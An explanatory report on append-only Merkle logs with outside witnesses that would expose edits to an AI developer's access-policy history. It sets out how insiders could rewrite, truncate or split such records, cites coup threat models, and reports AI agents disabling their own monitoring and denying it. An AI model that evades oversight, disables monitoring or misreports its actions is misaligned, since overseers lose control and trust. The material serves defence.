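# Tamper-evident, externally witnessed histories of access-policy versions at AI developers

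## Who can change the access rules at an AI developer, and how the record can be falsified

An AI developer's access policy is the set of machine-readable rules that determine who or what may use, copy or change a model, its weights or its safeguards. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it outside the company's control. Companies revise the policy as staff, models and risks change. Each revision creates a new policy version, which is the complete policy in force until the next revision. Anyone who later wants to know what a person could do with a model on a given day has to find the version in force that day.

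A tamper-evident, externally witnessed history of access-policy versions lets outsiders detect later edits. The developer enters each version in an append-only log, built on a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree, and signs a short summary of the log as it grows. Outside organisations, called witnesses, keep the summaries and refuse to endorse a new one that conflicts with earlier ones. Similar logs are already used to monitor the certificates that identify websites. The people who administer an AI developer's access rules can often edit the records of those rules too, which gives the developer or its regulators a reason to want such a log.

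### What the policy governs, and who edits it

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 and shows roughly what such a policy contains. An employee who needs the model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also runs classifiers, language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block material relevant to biological weapons. It can exempt customers it has vetted from some of this blocking. Someone also chooses the monitoring settings, including which events the company records and which of them raise an alarm.

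The policy also covers models that the public has never seen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Until a model is announced, outsiders may not know there is a model to ask about.

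Specialised teams write and run these rules. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a group that builds the "policy plane" for access by people, AI agents, automated workloads and internal services across several clouds. The group's main tool, Access Manager, is meant to make routine access automatic and sensitive access temporary and accountable. The advertisement also mentions "break-glass" access, an emergency override that OpenAI wants to keep exceptional. OpenAI requires several people to approve infrastructure changes and any grant of access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a summary of the company's own account from June 2024.

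Two-person approval is a real obstacle to a lone employee, but it does not settle who controls the rules, because the approval requirement is itself a rule that somebody has the technical power to change. *Versioning IAM policies*, Amazon Web Services' manual for its permission system, describes two separate permissions that let their holder change the version of a policy in force, one by creating a new version and the other by switching to an old one. An organisation that wants to stop somebody from doing this must deny both permissions, and anyone who can edit that denial can lift it. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. It also placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard for those controls, and defined them as people who have standing access to the systems that process model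 weights or can request temporary access. That definition probably includes many of the people who could edit the access policy.

AI agents also change settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off automatic alerts to the security team and that another had removed a monitoring integration and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

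### Why a senior insider might want an unrecorded rule

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most serious motive, which is to use AI to help a small group seize control of a state. It observes that even dictators have depended on large numbers of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would reduce that dependence for whoever controlled them, so who had access would matter a great deal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public for a long time, and perhaps from most employees. These restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on the ground that monitoring slows the work or creates legal liability.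 Staff would find the demand hard to resist. Heads of state could make similar demands in the name of national security. If AI systems then took over the research, fewer human employees would need access, and fewer would be in a position to notice who had it.

This argument rests on scenarios about AI systems much more capable than those of April 2025, although chief executives already have the authority the scenarios give them. Forethought grants that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. But it argues that they would still help, because many potential abusers are opportunists who would act only if they already had the means, and because other powerful parties would resist losing information they had come to rely on. Forethought therefore calls for security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders, which is much more than Anthropic's 2025 standard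 aimed to provide.

People can have more ordinary reasons than a coup to hide a rule change. A team that dropped a safeguard to meet a deadline would have a reason to alter the record after an accident, and so would an executive facing a lawsuit.

### Altering the record, or keeping a rule out of it

Suppose a lab has had eight versions of its access policy. Version 3 let one executive use an unreleased model for a week without logging, and version 4 withdrew that permission. Because the use was unlogged, no record of the executive's prompts or the model's outputs survives. An investigator relying on the lab's own files could learn of that week only from the text of version 3.

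In one variant of the story, the lab records version 3 correctly, but months later an administrator deletes the clause about the executive from the record. The history still lists eight versions with plausible dates, and version 3 now looks like routine maintenance. This is a retroactive change, meaning an edit to the record of past policy versions. Other examples would be deleting version 3 entirely, or backdating version 4 so that version 3 appears to have been in force for an hour instead of a week.

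In the other variant, a hidden change, a rule takes effect without appearing in the record shown to outsiders. The administrator loads version 3 directly into the software that grants and refuses requests, leaves it there for a week and then restores the old rules. Anyone who reads the history sees only the other seven versions, with no sign that different rules were ever in force.

The two call for different defences. If the record was once true, a copy or even a fingerprint of it held by someone outside the lab will expose a later edit. If it was never true, every copy will contain the same error, so to catch the hidden variant somebody has to compare the record with the rules the software was actually applying. The Certificate Transparency project, which shares its name with the system of website-certificate logs mentioned above, promotes tamper-evident logs with the claim that they make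 it "impossible for a malicious insider to cover their tracks". That is about right for an insider who edits version 3 after outsiders have a copy or fingerprint of it, but the log alone won't expose an insider who never enters version 3.

### Hash functions and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a text of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. So if an outsider holds the hash of the true version 3 and the lab later produces an altered version 3, the outsider can detect the change by hashing the altered text and comparing the hashes, even without having seen the original.

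A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a private key, which stays secret. The signer computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the text. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the private key signed exactly that text. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes a typical case. To sign a summary of its audit logs, AWS builds a string from certain fields of the summary, hashes it with SHA-256, and signs the hash with RSA, using a private key unique to the region.

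A valid signature does not prove that the text is true, that the signer signed it on the date it bears, or that the signer signed no other version. A lab that signs every policy version with its own key can write a new version 3 a year later, sign it, and discard the original. Both signatures would be valid, and someone who had only the new text would have no reason to suspect the change.

### Git histories and cloud audit records

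Engineering teams commonly keep configuration in git, the standard software for tracking versions of files. Git offers some protection against falsified records because each commit, or saved change, contains the hash of the commit before it. If an administrator alters version 3, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all later commits. Someone who had written down the old hash of version 8 would notice the mismatch.

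But git also has commands for rewriting history, which engineers use for legitimate purposes such as removing a password committed by mistake. The owner of a repository can alter version 3, let git recompute everything after it and overwrite the central copy, which leaves a consistent history of eight versions. A colleague who still had the old copy would run into a conflict, but an auditor who arrived later would see nothing wrong. The dates wouldn't reveal the change either, because the person making a commit can set them to anything.

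Anthropic requires signed commits, and additional reviews for some changes, in its repositories for model weights and security infrastructure. This makes forgery harder. If different people signed versions 4 to 8, rewriting version 3 invalidates all their signatures, because each of those commits contains a hash that the rewrite changes. The forger needs their cooperation, their keys or a plausible reason for signing everything again. Signed commits do nothing against the hidden variant, because an administrator who changes the running system directly never makes a commit.

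Cloud providers keep a limited history of policy versions. AWS stores at most five versions of a customer's managed policy, which is a reusable policy that an administrator can attach to many users. To save a sixth, the administrator must first delete an old one, and may delete any version except the one in force. A lab that kept its eight versions there would have had to delete at least three by now, so a missing version 3 would not look suspicious. AWS does not reuse version numbers, so a list that runs v1, v2, v5, v7, v8 shows that other versions once existed, but not what they permitted. An administrator can also put an old version back in force without creating a new one, so the stored versions alone do not show which rules applied in a given week. AWS keeps no versions of inline policies, which an administrator writes into a single user or role.

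CloudTrail, the AWS service that records administrative actions in a customer's account, comes closer to what an outsider would need. It can produce a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest lists the hashes of the log files delivered in that hour and includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. AWS holds the signing key, so the customer's administrators cannot produce a falsified log that passes validation. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* calls it "computationally infeasible" to modify, delete or forge the log files without detection. This is true of files that CloudTrail has already delivered, provided that somebody runs the validation and the digests still exist.

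Administrators retain control at other points. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* describes validation as optional when creating or updating a trail. It is on by default for new trails in the web console and set by an explicit option on the command line. The logs and digests are both kept in the customer's storage, so an administrator with enough authority over that storage can delete the oldest months of both. To a visitor, this looks much like the routine expiry of old logs. CloudTrail also records activity in AWS, so a rule inside a company's own software, of the kind that OpenAI built in Access Manager, can change without producing any AWS event that shows what the rule now permits.

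### What outsiders can check today

Outside checks on AI developers have so far concentrated on the models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report that specialist groups test models for dangerous capabilities and that security certifications cover some standard controls. They find little evidence that such assurance extends to company-wide governance or organisational controls. They propose an internal audit function that reports to the board and could examine access controls, logging and the power to override decisions, among other things. These auditors could interview staff as well as read files, which gives them some chance of detecting a falsified history, but they would depend on whatever files the administrators had kept.

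California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. They suggest that indicators of insider threat should go mainly to regulators, in confidence. Developers write the risk reports themselves, so if version 3 is missing from a developer's records, an employee could compile the report in good faith and still omit the executive's week.

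A limited search of public documents in late 2026 found no AI developer that keeps an externally witnessed log of its internal access rules. One may exist unannounced, since companies publish little about these systems. Forethought proposes something similar for the models themselves: hashing the weights immediately after training, storing the hash in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it. That would reveal tampering with the unreleased model in the example, but not the executive's use of it.

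## How a Merkle log exposes edits to past entries

An outsider who holds the hash of version 3 can detect a change to version 3. To check the whole history this way, the outsider would need a separate hash for every version, and those hashes would not show the order of the versions or whether the lab had left one out. Hash chains and Merkle trees solve these problems by reducing an ordered list of any length to a single hash.

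### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the developer hashes each version together with the previous value of the chain. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), write the rule as

```
C(i) = H( C(i-1) || X(i) )
```

where X(i) is the i-th entry, H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Git histories and CloudTrail digests are chains of this general kind. An outsider who has kept only C(8), which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, can detect an edit to any of the eight versions, a missing version, or two versions in the wrong order.

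The work of checking a chain grows in proportion to its length. To prove that version 3 belongs to the chain ending in C(8), the lab must supply C(2) and versions 3 to 8, because the verifier has to repeat every step. This is easy with eight versions. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event is present would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. The tree they proposed instead needed about 3 KB. They concluded that chains suit only logs with few events, or auditors who receive every event anyway.

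A log of access-policy versions alone might well have few entries. Ten thousand versions would produce 320 KB of hashes, which any laptop can check in an instant. The case for a tree is stronger if the developer also wants to log each request that its software grants or refuses, since that could mean millions of entries. A tree also helps with compatibility, because the common format for sharing a log's state with outsiders assumes one.

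### Building the tree

Ralph Merkle introduced hash trees in a doctoral thesis of 1979, according to Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). Most current logs follow the version that Laurie, Langley and Kasper set out in *Certificate Transparency* (2013), a technical specification also known as RFC 6962. It has two main formulas:

```
leaf hash = SHA-256( 0x00 || entry )
node hash = SHA-256( 0x01 || left hash || right hash )
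```

Here, 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the successor to this specification, keeps both formulas but allows different logs to use different hash functions.

The log software first hashes each of the lab's eight policy versions to get the leaf hashes, h1 to h8. It then combines neighbouring hashes, so h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It combines these four results into h1234 and h5678, and those two into the root hash, R8.

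```
                          R8
                 /                  \
            h1234                    h5678
           /     \                  /     \
        h12       h34            h56       h78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The tree contains fifteen hashes, and R8 depends on every character of all eight versions.

The prefixes prevent leaves from being confused with nodes. Without them, h12 would be the plain hash of a 64-byte string, h1 followed by h2. A dishonest lab could present this string and the matching strings for the other three pairs as entries, creating a log of four entries with the same root as the real log of eight. The fake entries would look random, but so would the real entries in a log that stores only hashes of confidential policies. With the prefixes, the string has one hash as an entry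 and a different one as a pair of child hashes. A verifier who also checked the number of entries would catch this trick, but the prefixes remove the ambiguity from the root itself. RFC 6962 describes them as necessary for "second preimage resistance", meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given one.

A log rarely has exactly four, eight or sixteen entries. For any other size, the software splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, and then treats each part in the same way. Six versions split into the first four and the last two, so the root at size 6 is

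```
R6 = SHA-256( 0x01 || h1234 || h56 )
```

The number of entries completely determines the shape of the tree, which leaves the log operator no choice about where an entry goes.

### Proving that version 3 is in the log

An investigator who has R8 and receives a text that the lab calls version 3 can check it without seeing the other seven versions. The lab supplies an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes from which the investigator can recompute the root. To make one, the software starts at the top of the tree. At each split it follows the half that contains version 3 and notes the hash of the other half. This gives h5678, then h12, then h4. RFC 6962 lists them from the bottom up, so the proof is [h4, h12, h5678]. The investigator computes:

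```
h3    = SHA-256( 0x00 || version 3 )
h34   = SHA-256( 0x01 || h3    || h4 )
h1234 = SHA-256( 0x01 || h12   || h34 )
R8    = SHA-256( 0x01 || h1234 || h5678 )
```

If the last line matches the R8 that the investigator already holds, version 3 is in the log. The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left. RFC 6962 counts from zero, so version 3 is number 2, or 010 in binary. Read from the right, each 0 means that the supplied hash goes on the right, and each 1 means that it goes on the left. In a tree of eight entries, the proof therefore establishes that the text is the third entry.

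Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 640 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

The investigator may have an old root and want to know whether the current log still contains everything the old one did. A consistency proof answers this question. Suppose that the investigator recorded the root at size 4, R4, which is the same as h1234. The lab need supply only one hash, h5678, and the investigator checks that

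```
R8 = SHA-256( 0x01 || R4 || h5678 )
```

The calculation uses the old root, R4, unchanged. If the result is R8, the first four entries of the current log must be the same four that R4 was computed from, since otherwise the lab would have found two different inputs with the same hash.

Starting from size 6 takes more hashes, because R6 is not one of the hashes in the larger tree. When versions 7 and 8 arrived, h56 combined with h78 instead of directly with h1234. The lab therefore supplies [h56, h78, h1234], and the investigator computes both roots from these three hashes:

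```
R6 = SHA-256( 0x01 || h1234 || h56 )
R8 = SHA-256( 0x01 || h1234 || SHA-256( 0x01 || h56 || h78 ) )
```

Both must match. The hashes that produce the old root, h1234 and h56, are also used to compute the new one, so the first six entries have not changed. RFC 6962 limits a consistency proof to one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up. The maximum is therefore 4 hashes for eight entries and 21 for a million.

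After a successful check, the investigator can discard R6 and keep only R8, because R8 commits to every entry that R6 did. Someone watching a log for years therefore needs to store only one root and the log's size, replacing both whenever the log grows.

### What happens when someone alters version 3

Suppose an administrator deletes the clause about the executive from version 3. The leaf hash becomes h3′, which changes h34, h1234 and the root to h34′, h1234′ and R8′. The other eleven hashes stay the same, including h4, h12 and h5678, the three that proved the true version 3. Those three will therefore also prove the false version to anybody who accepts R8′ as the root.

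People who hold older roots will not accept the altered log. Someone with R8 can hash the altered text with h4, h12 and h5678 and will get R8′, the root the lab now presents, instead of R8. Someone with R4 asks for a consistency proof and receives h5678. Combining it with R4 gives R8, not R8′. To replace h5678 with a value that works, the lab would have to find a second input that hashes to R8′, which nobody knows how to do. Someone with R6 needs the lab to supply h1234 to check both R6 and R8′. The altered value fails to produce R6, and the original fails to produce R8′.

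Someone who has only the root at size 2 will not detect the edit. That root is h12, which the edit did not change, so the lab can give a valid proof that the altered log extends it. An old root protects only the entries that were already in the log when the outsider obtained it.

Backdating version 4 fails in the same way as editing version 3, if the date is part of the entry. Deleting version 3 is easier to notice because versions 4 to 8 each move up a place, every combined hash except h12 changes, and the log shrinks from eight entries to seven. The hashes do not reveal the original text in any of these cases. The holder of R4 learns that the lab has changed something in the first four versions, but would need a surviving copy of version 3 to learn about the executive's week.

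### What a checkpoint contains

An outsider needs to be able to show that an old root came from the lab, so the log operator publishes its roots in checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's size and root hash. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification for the format, requires three lines of text and a signature. The lines give, in order, a unique name for the log, the number of entries, and the root hash encoded in 44 characters. The specification's example checkpoint is only a few lines long, although its log has 20,852,163 entries.

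By signing the root, the operator in effect signs every entry below it. The specification forbids an operator to sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one, so if the lab signs two checkpoints for size 8 with different roots, anyone who has both can prove that it broke this rule. Cox notes that the operator could disown the checkpoints only by claiming that somebody else had taken control of its system.

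The checkpoint's three lines do not include a date. The signed tree head in RFC 6962, an earlier equivalent, includes a timestamp, but the log operator supplies it. For independent evidence of when a checkpoint existed, someone outside the lab has to record when it arrived.

### From linked timestamps to tamper-evident logs

Much of this design comes from earlier work on proving a document's date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the laboratory notebook, whose sewn, numbered pages make it hard to insert a page later. They proposed a service that issues numbered certificates, each containing the hash of the previous client's document and a hash that links it to earlier certificates. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients had already received. The one remaining attack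 they identified is to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough that even a suspicious challenger gives up before reaching the end.

An AI developer's policy log is more exposed to that attack than the timestamping service was. The service had many clients with separate interests, and some of them would keep their certificates. A developer is the only party adding entries to its own log, so nobody else has a record that could contradict the log unless the developer provides one.

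In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta replaced the chain with trees, which reduced the work of checking N documents from N steps to about log N. They suggested printing each day's root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. They also imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and sends the final value for each period to an outside group, which is close to what a policy log requires. The company Surety has used linked hashes since 1995 and was still printing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020).

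The 1992 paper also describes how to keep timestamps trustworthy as hash functions become insecure. Cox points out that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, that researchers had found a practical attack on it by 2017, and that SHA-256 will eventually fail too. Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping a document again with a newer method before the old one breaks. The new timestamp must cover both the document and its old certificate. If it covered only the certificate, a forger who could find two texts with the same hash could later swap the document. A court might want a policy history decades after the event, so a developer would need to plan for at least one renewal.

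Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), from a separate line of research, describes a way to protect logs on a computer that an intruder might take over. The logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Friday cannot compute Thursday's key from the current one, and so cannot forge Thursday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, and their scheme assumes that the machine was honest until then. A developer that secretly kept its first key could compute all the later ones and rewrite the log from the beginning.

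In 2009, Crosby and Wallach treated the log operator as untrusted from the start, even though it writes and signs the whole log. They designed a "history tree" that lets the operator prove that a later signed snapshot preserves the history in an earlier one. Their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a policy log would need. They also stressed that the proofs expose tampering only if somebody asks for them. If an operator knows that nobody will check a snapshot, it can alter the events that the snapshot covers.

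### Certificate Transparency and logs for software

RFC 6962 uses this tree, with small changes to how incomplete trees are handled, to expose certificates that should never have been issued. A certificate tells a browser that it has reached the real owner of a website, and any of several hundred organisations can issue one for any site. In August 2011, somebody used a false certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to intercept the connections of users in Iran. In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie (2014) recounts that DigiNotar had known about a break-in for more than a month. Later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all.

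Under Certificate Transparency, issuers submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers can refuse certificates that no log has accepted. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. Logging does not verify that a certificate is legitimate or prevent anyone from issuing a false one.

Certificate logs also allow a delay before a new certificate is added. Google's designers first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in a log, but issuers would not accept the wait, which could have run to hours or days when networks failed. Instead, the log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. In 2014 Laurie expected that period to be between several hours and a couple of days. A misissued certificate can be in use for that long before anyone can find it in the log. An AI developer changes its rules much less often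 than issuers produce certificates, so it could probably wait until each change is logged before putting it into effect.

Software distributors use similar logs to make sure that everyone receives the same program, a practice called binary transparency when the log covers finished, installable software. The checksum database for the Go programming language does this for source code by recording hashes of public packages. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem*, explain why they chose a log over a trusted server that would sign each package. An attacker who took over such a server could sign a malicious package and send it to one victim, with little risk of discovery. Having three or five servers vote would make the attack harder, but would not reveal it if it succeeded. With a log, each programmer's computer stores the latest signed root it has received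 and stops the build if a later root is inconsistent with it. The Go tools have used the database by default since version 1.13.

Google introduced a log of the operating system images for its Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). It has since added its own Android apps, starting with those released after May 1, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Google says researchers can use the published data to detect unauthorised changes to the operating system even when the files have valid digital signatures. Similarly, a lab's valid signature on a policy version does not rule out an unauthorised change.

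In these precedents, outsiders already handle the logged data. Programmers' computers collect roots from the Go database automatically as they download packages, and website owners know which certificates they asked for. Nobody outside an AI developer routinely handles its internal access policy, so the developer or a regulator would have to arrange for somebody to collect the checkpoints.

### Rebuilding the tree, or dropping its newest entries

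Suppose the lab holds the only copies of the log and of every checkpoint. After altering version 3, it recomputes four hashes, which takes a fraction of a second, and signs a new checkpoint for R8′. It can also sign replacement checkpoints for sizes 4 and 6, with any dates it likes. An auditor who arrives the following year will find that every signature and proof is valid. The ban on signing inconsistent checkpoints doesn't help, because the auditor has no checkpoint from before the change to compare with the new ones.

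Hiding the newest entries is easier still. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), call this a truncation attack and show that Schneier and Kelsey's hash chain does not reveal it, because each value in the chain protects only the entries up to that point. A Merkle root has the same limit. To hide versions 7 and 8, the lab can show the auditor the first six versions and the genuine checkpoint it signed at size 6, without forging anything. Ma and Tsudik's remedy merges the signatures on all the entries into one, which an intruder who arrives later cannot undo, but it does not protect against an operator that has held the signing keys since the beginning.

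A lab can combine the two methods. Once version 4 has ended the executive's week of unlogged use, the lab could roll the log back to size 2 and add harmless versions in place of versions 3 and 4. The new history is a valid extension of the checkpoint for size 2. Only someone with a checkpoint made at size 3 or later, before the rollback, could show that another history had existed.

Official descriptions of Certificate Transparency have become more cautious about whether edits will be detected. In 2013, RFC 6962 called violations of the append-only rule "promptly and publicly detectable", because users were expected to compare the roots they had received, by a method to be specified later. RFC 9162, published in 2021, acknowledges that a log's operator can evade its checks by showing different views of the log to different people, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted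 third party, which is the kind of trust an AI developer's log is supposed to make unnecessary.

An edit to version 3 can be exposed only if someone outside the developer's control obtains a checkpoint while the true version 3 is in the log, keeps it, and later demands proof that the current log is consistent with it. If outsiders collect checkpoints daily, the developer has at most a day after logging version 3 to remove it unnoticed. If they collect one a month, the executive's whole week could fall between two collections, and the developer could remove both versions before anyone outside had a checkpoint that covered them.

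## How outside witnesses prevent rewriting and split views

A witness is an outside party whose server automatically fetches a log's checkpoints, stores them and requests consistency proofs, so nobody has to remember to do this by hand. The server signs a new checkpoint only if it extends the last one the server accepted from that log. This signature, called a cosignature, appears on the checkpoint beside the log operator's.

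Witnesses protect against two kinds of cheating. In a rewrite, the lab alters version 3 and signs a new checkpoint for the altered history. In a split view, the lab keeps two conflicting logs and shows each to a different audience. An auditor might see a log with the clause about the executive, while a regulator sees one without it. Each log would be internally consistent, so each audience could collect checkpoints for years and find nothing wrong.

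### What a witness checks

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* comes from C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Suppose that a witness last cosigned the lab's log at size 6, and the lab has since added versions 7 and 8. The lab sends the witness a request which, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
old 6
h56
h78
h1234

lab.example/access-policy
8
R8
— lab.example/access-policy  (the lab's signature)
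```

The first line gives the size of the last checkpoint the witness cosigned. The next three lines are the consistency proof from size 6 to size 8, and the rest is the new checkpoint.

The witness looks up the log's name and checks the lab's signature against the public key it has on file. It then checks that the last size it cosigned was 6. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it last cosigned, so a lab that has lost track can try again. Next it checks the consistency proof against its stored root, R6, and the new root, R8. If the proof is valid, it stores the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature with the current time.

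A lab that has altered version 3 cannot get a witness that has stored R8 to cosign the altered history. If the lab submits the altered root, R8′, at size 8, the witness refuses because it already has a different root for that size. Adding a ninth version first does not help, because the lab cannot produce a valid consistency proof from R8 to the altered history. If the lab rolls the log back to size 2, the old size in its request no longer matches the size the witness stored. The witness may keep a signed request that fails the consistency check, since it could be evidence of misconduct.

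The protocol requires the witness to check the old size and store the new checkpoint in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the lab submitted checkpoints of sizes 7 and 8 at the same moment, the witness might compare both with size 6, store and cosign size 8, and then overwrite it with size 7. The witness would then have no record of version 8 and would later accept a replacement for it.

A witness that has never seen the log has nothing to compare it with. The lab gives the old size as zero and sends no proof, and the witness accepts whatever history it receives. Niels pointed out in 2022, on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project that builds transparency logs, that a single cosignature might be the witness's first and so proves nothing about the log's past. Two cosignatures from the same witness prove that every entry covered by the smaller checkpoint is still in the larger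 one. A lab that wanted its whole history to be credible would therefore need witnesses from version 1.

The witness sees only hashes, never the policies themselves, so it would cosign a version giving the executive permanent unlogged access as readily as one correcting a typing error. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* notes that a witness likewise cannot tell whether the device firmware in a log is genuine. Monitors, who read the entries, make that judgement. Mih (2026) adds in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft standard for private logs with public checkpoints, that a witness cannot serve as a backup because it never had the records.

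### How many witnesses would have to cheat

If everyone relied on one witness, it could stop the log by failing or defeat the scheme by being dishonest. Readers of a log therefore choose n witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if a quorum of at least k of them have cosigned it.

Suppose that the lab has obtained a quorum for each of two conflicting checkpoints, from groups A and B. Together the two groups cannot contain more than n witnesses, so

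```
|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B| ≤ n
|A ∩ B| ≥ k + k − n = 2k − n
```

If two conflicting checkpoints each carry signatures from k of the n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never cosigns conflicting checkpoints, so each of these witnesses has cheated or lost control of its key.

With five witnesses and a quorum of three, two quorums can share just one witness. The lab can show the true log to witnesses 1 and 2 and a false one to witnesses 4 and 5, then persuade witness 3 to sign both. Both logs reach a quorum even though the other four witnesses followed the protocol. With a quorum of four, at least three witnesses would have to cheat for both logs to be accepted, but the log would stall if two witnesses were offline, which a quorum of three can tolerate.

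| Witnesses (n) | Quorum (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The last two rows follow a rule that Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, take from research on distributed systems. To withstand f faulty witnesses, a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and a quorum of 2f + 1. Any two quorums then share at least f + 1 witnesses, at least one of whom is honest. For a policy log, a quorum of five out of seven witnesses looks better than any arrangement of five witnesses. Creating a split view would take as many dishonest witnesses as with a quorum of four out of five, but the log could tolerate one more absent witness.

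The figure 2k − n assumes that the lab planned its deception from the start and hid the true log from some of the witnesses. An administrator who decides months later to delete the clause from version 3 has a harder task. If a of the n witnesses have already cosigned the original, only the remaining n − a can honestly cosign a replacement, so at least k − (n − a) must cheat. If all five have cosigned the original, three must cheat to reach a quorum of three, and four to reach a quorum of four. Readers can use this by expecting cosignatures from every witness in normal times. If a witness has received nothing from the lab for a week, the lab may be saving it for a second history.

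Very large groups of witnesses are possible too. Syta and colleagues designed a protocol, CoSi, that combines thousands of cosignatures into one. Each witness i has a secret key x_i and a public key X_i = G^(x_i), where G is a fixed public element of a mathematical group in which recovering the exponent is impractical. To sign a statement S, the witnesses proceed as follows:

```
each witness picks a random v_i and sends   V_i = G^(v_i)
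the leader multiplies these together        V = V_1 · V_2 · … · V_n
and computes the challenge                  c = H( V || S )
each witness answers                        r_i = v_i − c·x_i
the leader adds the answers                 r = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n
```

The signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, a reader multiplies the public keys to get X and tests whether H( G^r · X^c || S ) equals c. The two are equal if everyone answered correctly, because the terms containing the secret keys cancel and leave V. Each witness must first prove that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise an attacker could choose a public key that cancels somebody else's and produce signatures that the victim appears to have joined. If witnesses are offline, the signature lists them as absent and the reader leaves their keys out of X.

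In tests with simulated network delays, CoSi collected cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, and the combined signature took up less than 100 bytes when nearly all of them took part. Collecting signatures separately became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A policy log with seven witnesses is well below that number and might do better with separate signatures, because the C2SP protocol now recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and CoSi's elliptic-curve signatures would not resist such attacks.

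### Why everyone must rely on the same witnesses

The quorum calculation assumes that all readers rely on the same n witnesses. An access-policy log has at least two kinds of reader. Monitors read the entries and look for rules that should not be there. Enforcement points, the programs that grant or refuse each request, use the log to determine which policy version to apply. Niels pointed out that if the enforcement points trust one set of witnesses and the monitors trust a completely different set, the log's operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. The lab could apply version 3 under cosignatures from the first set and show the monitors a history without it, even if every witness behaved honestly.

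Partial overlap between the two witness sets may not help much. If enforcement points require k₁ cosignatures and monitors require k₂, from a combined total of n witnesses, the two quorums must share at least k₁ + k₂ − n witnesses. Suppose enforcement points require three of witnesses 1 to 5, and monitors require three of witnesses 4 to 8. The combined total is eight, and 3 + 3 − 8 is negative, so the quorums need not overlap and the lab can show each group a different history without any dishonest witness. If both groups used the same five witnesses, the same thresholds would guarantee at least one shared witness.

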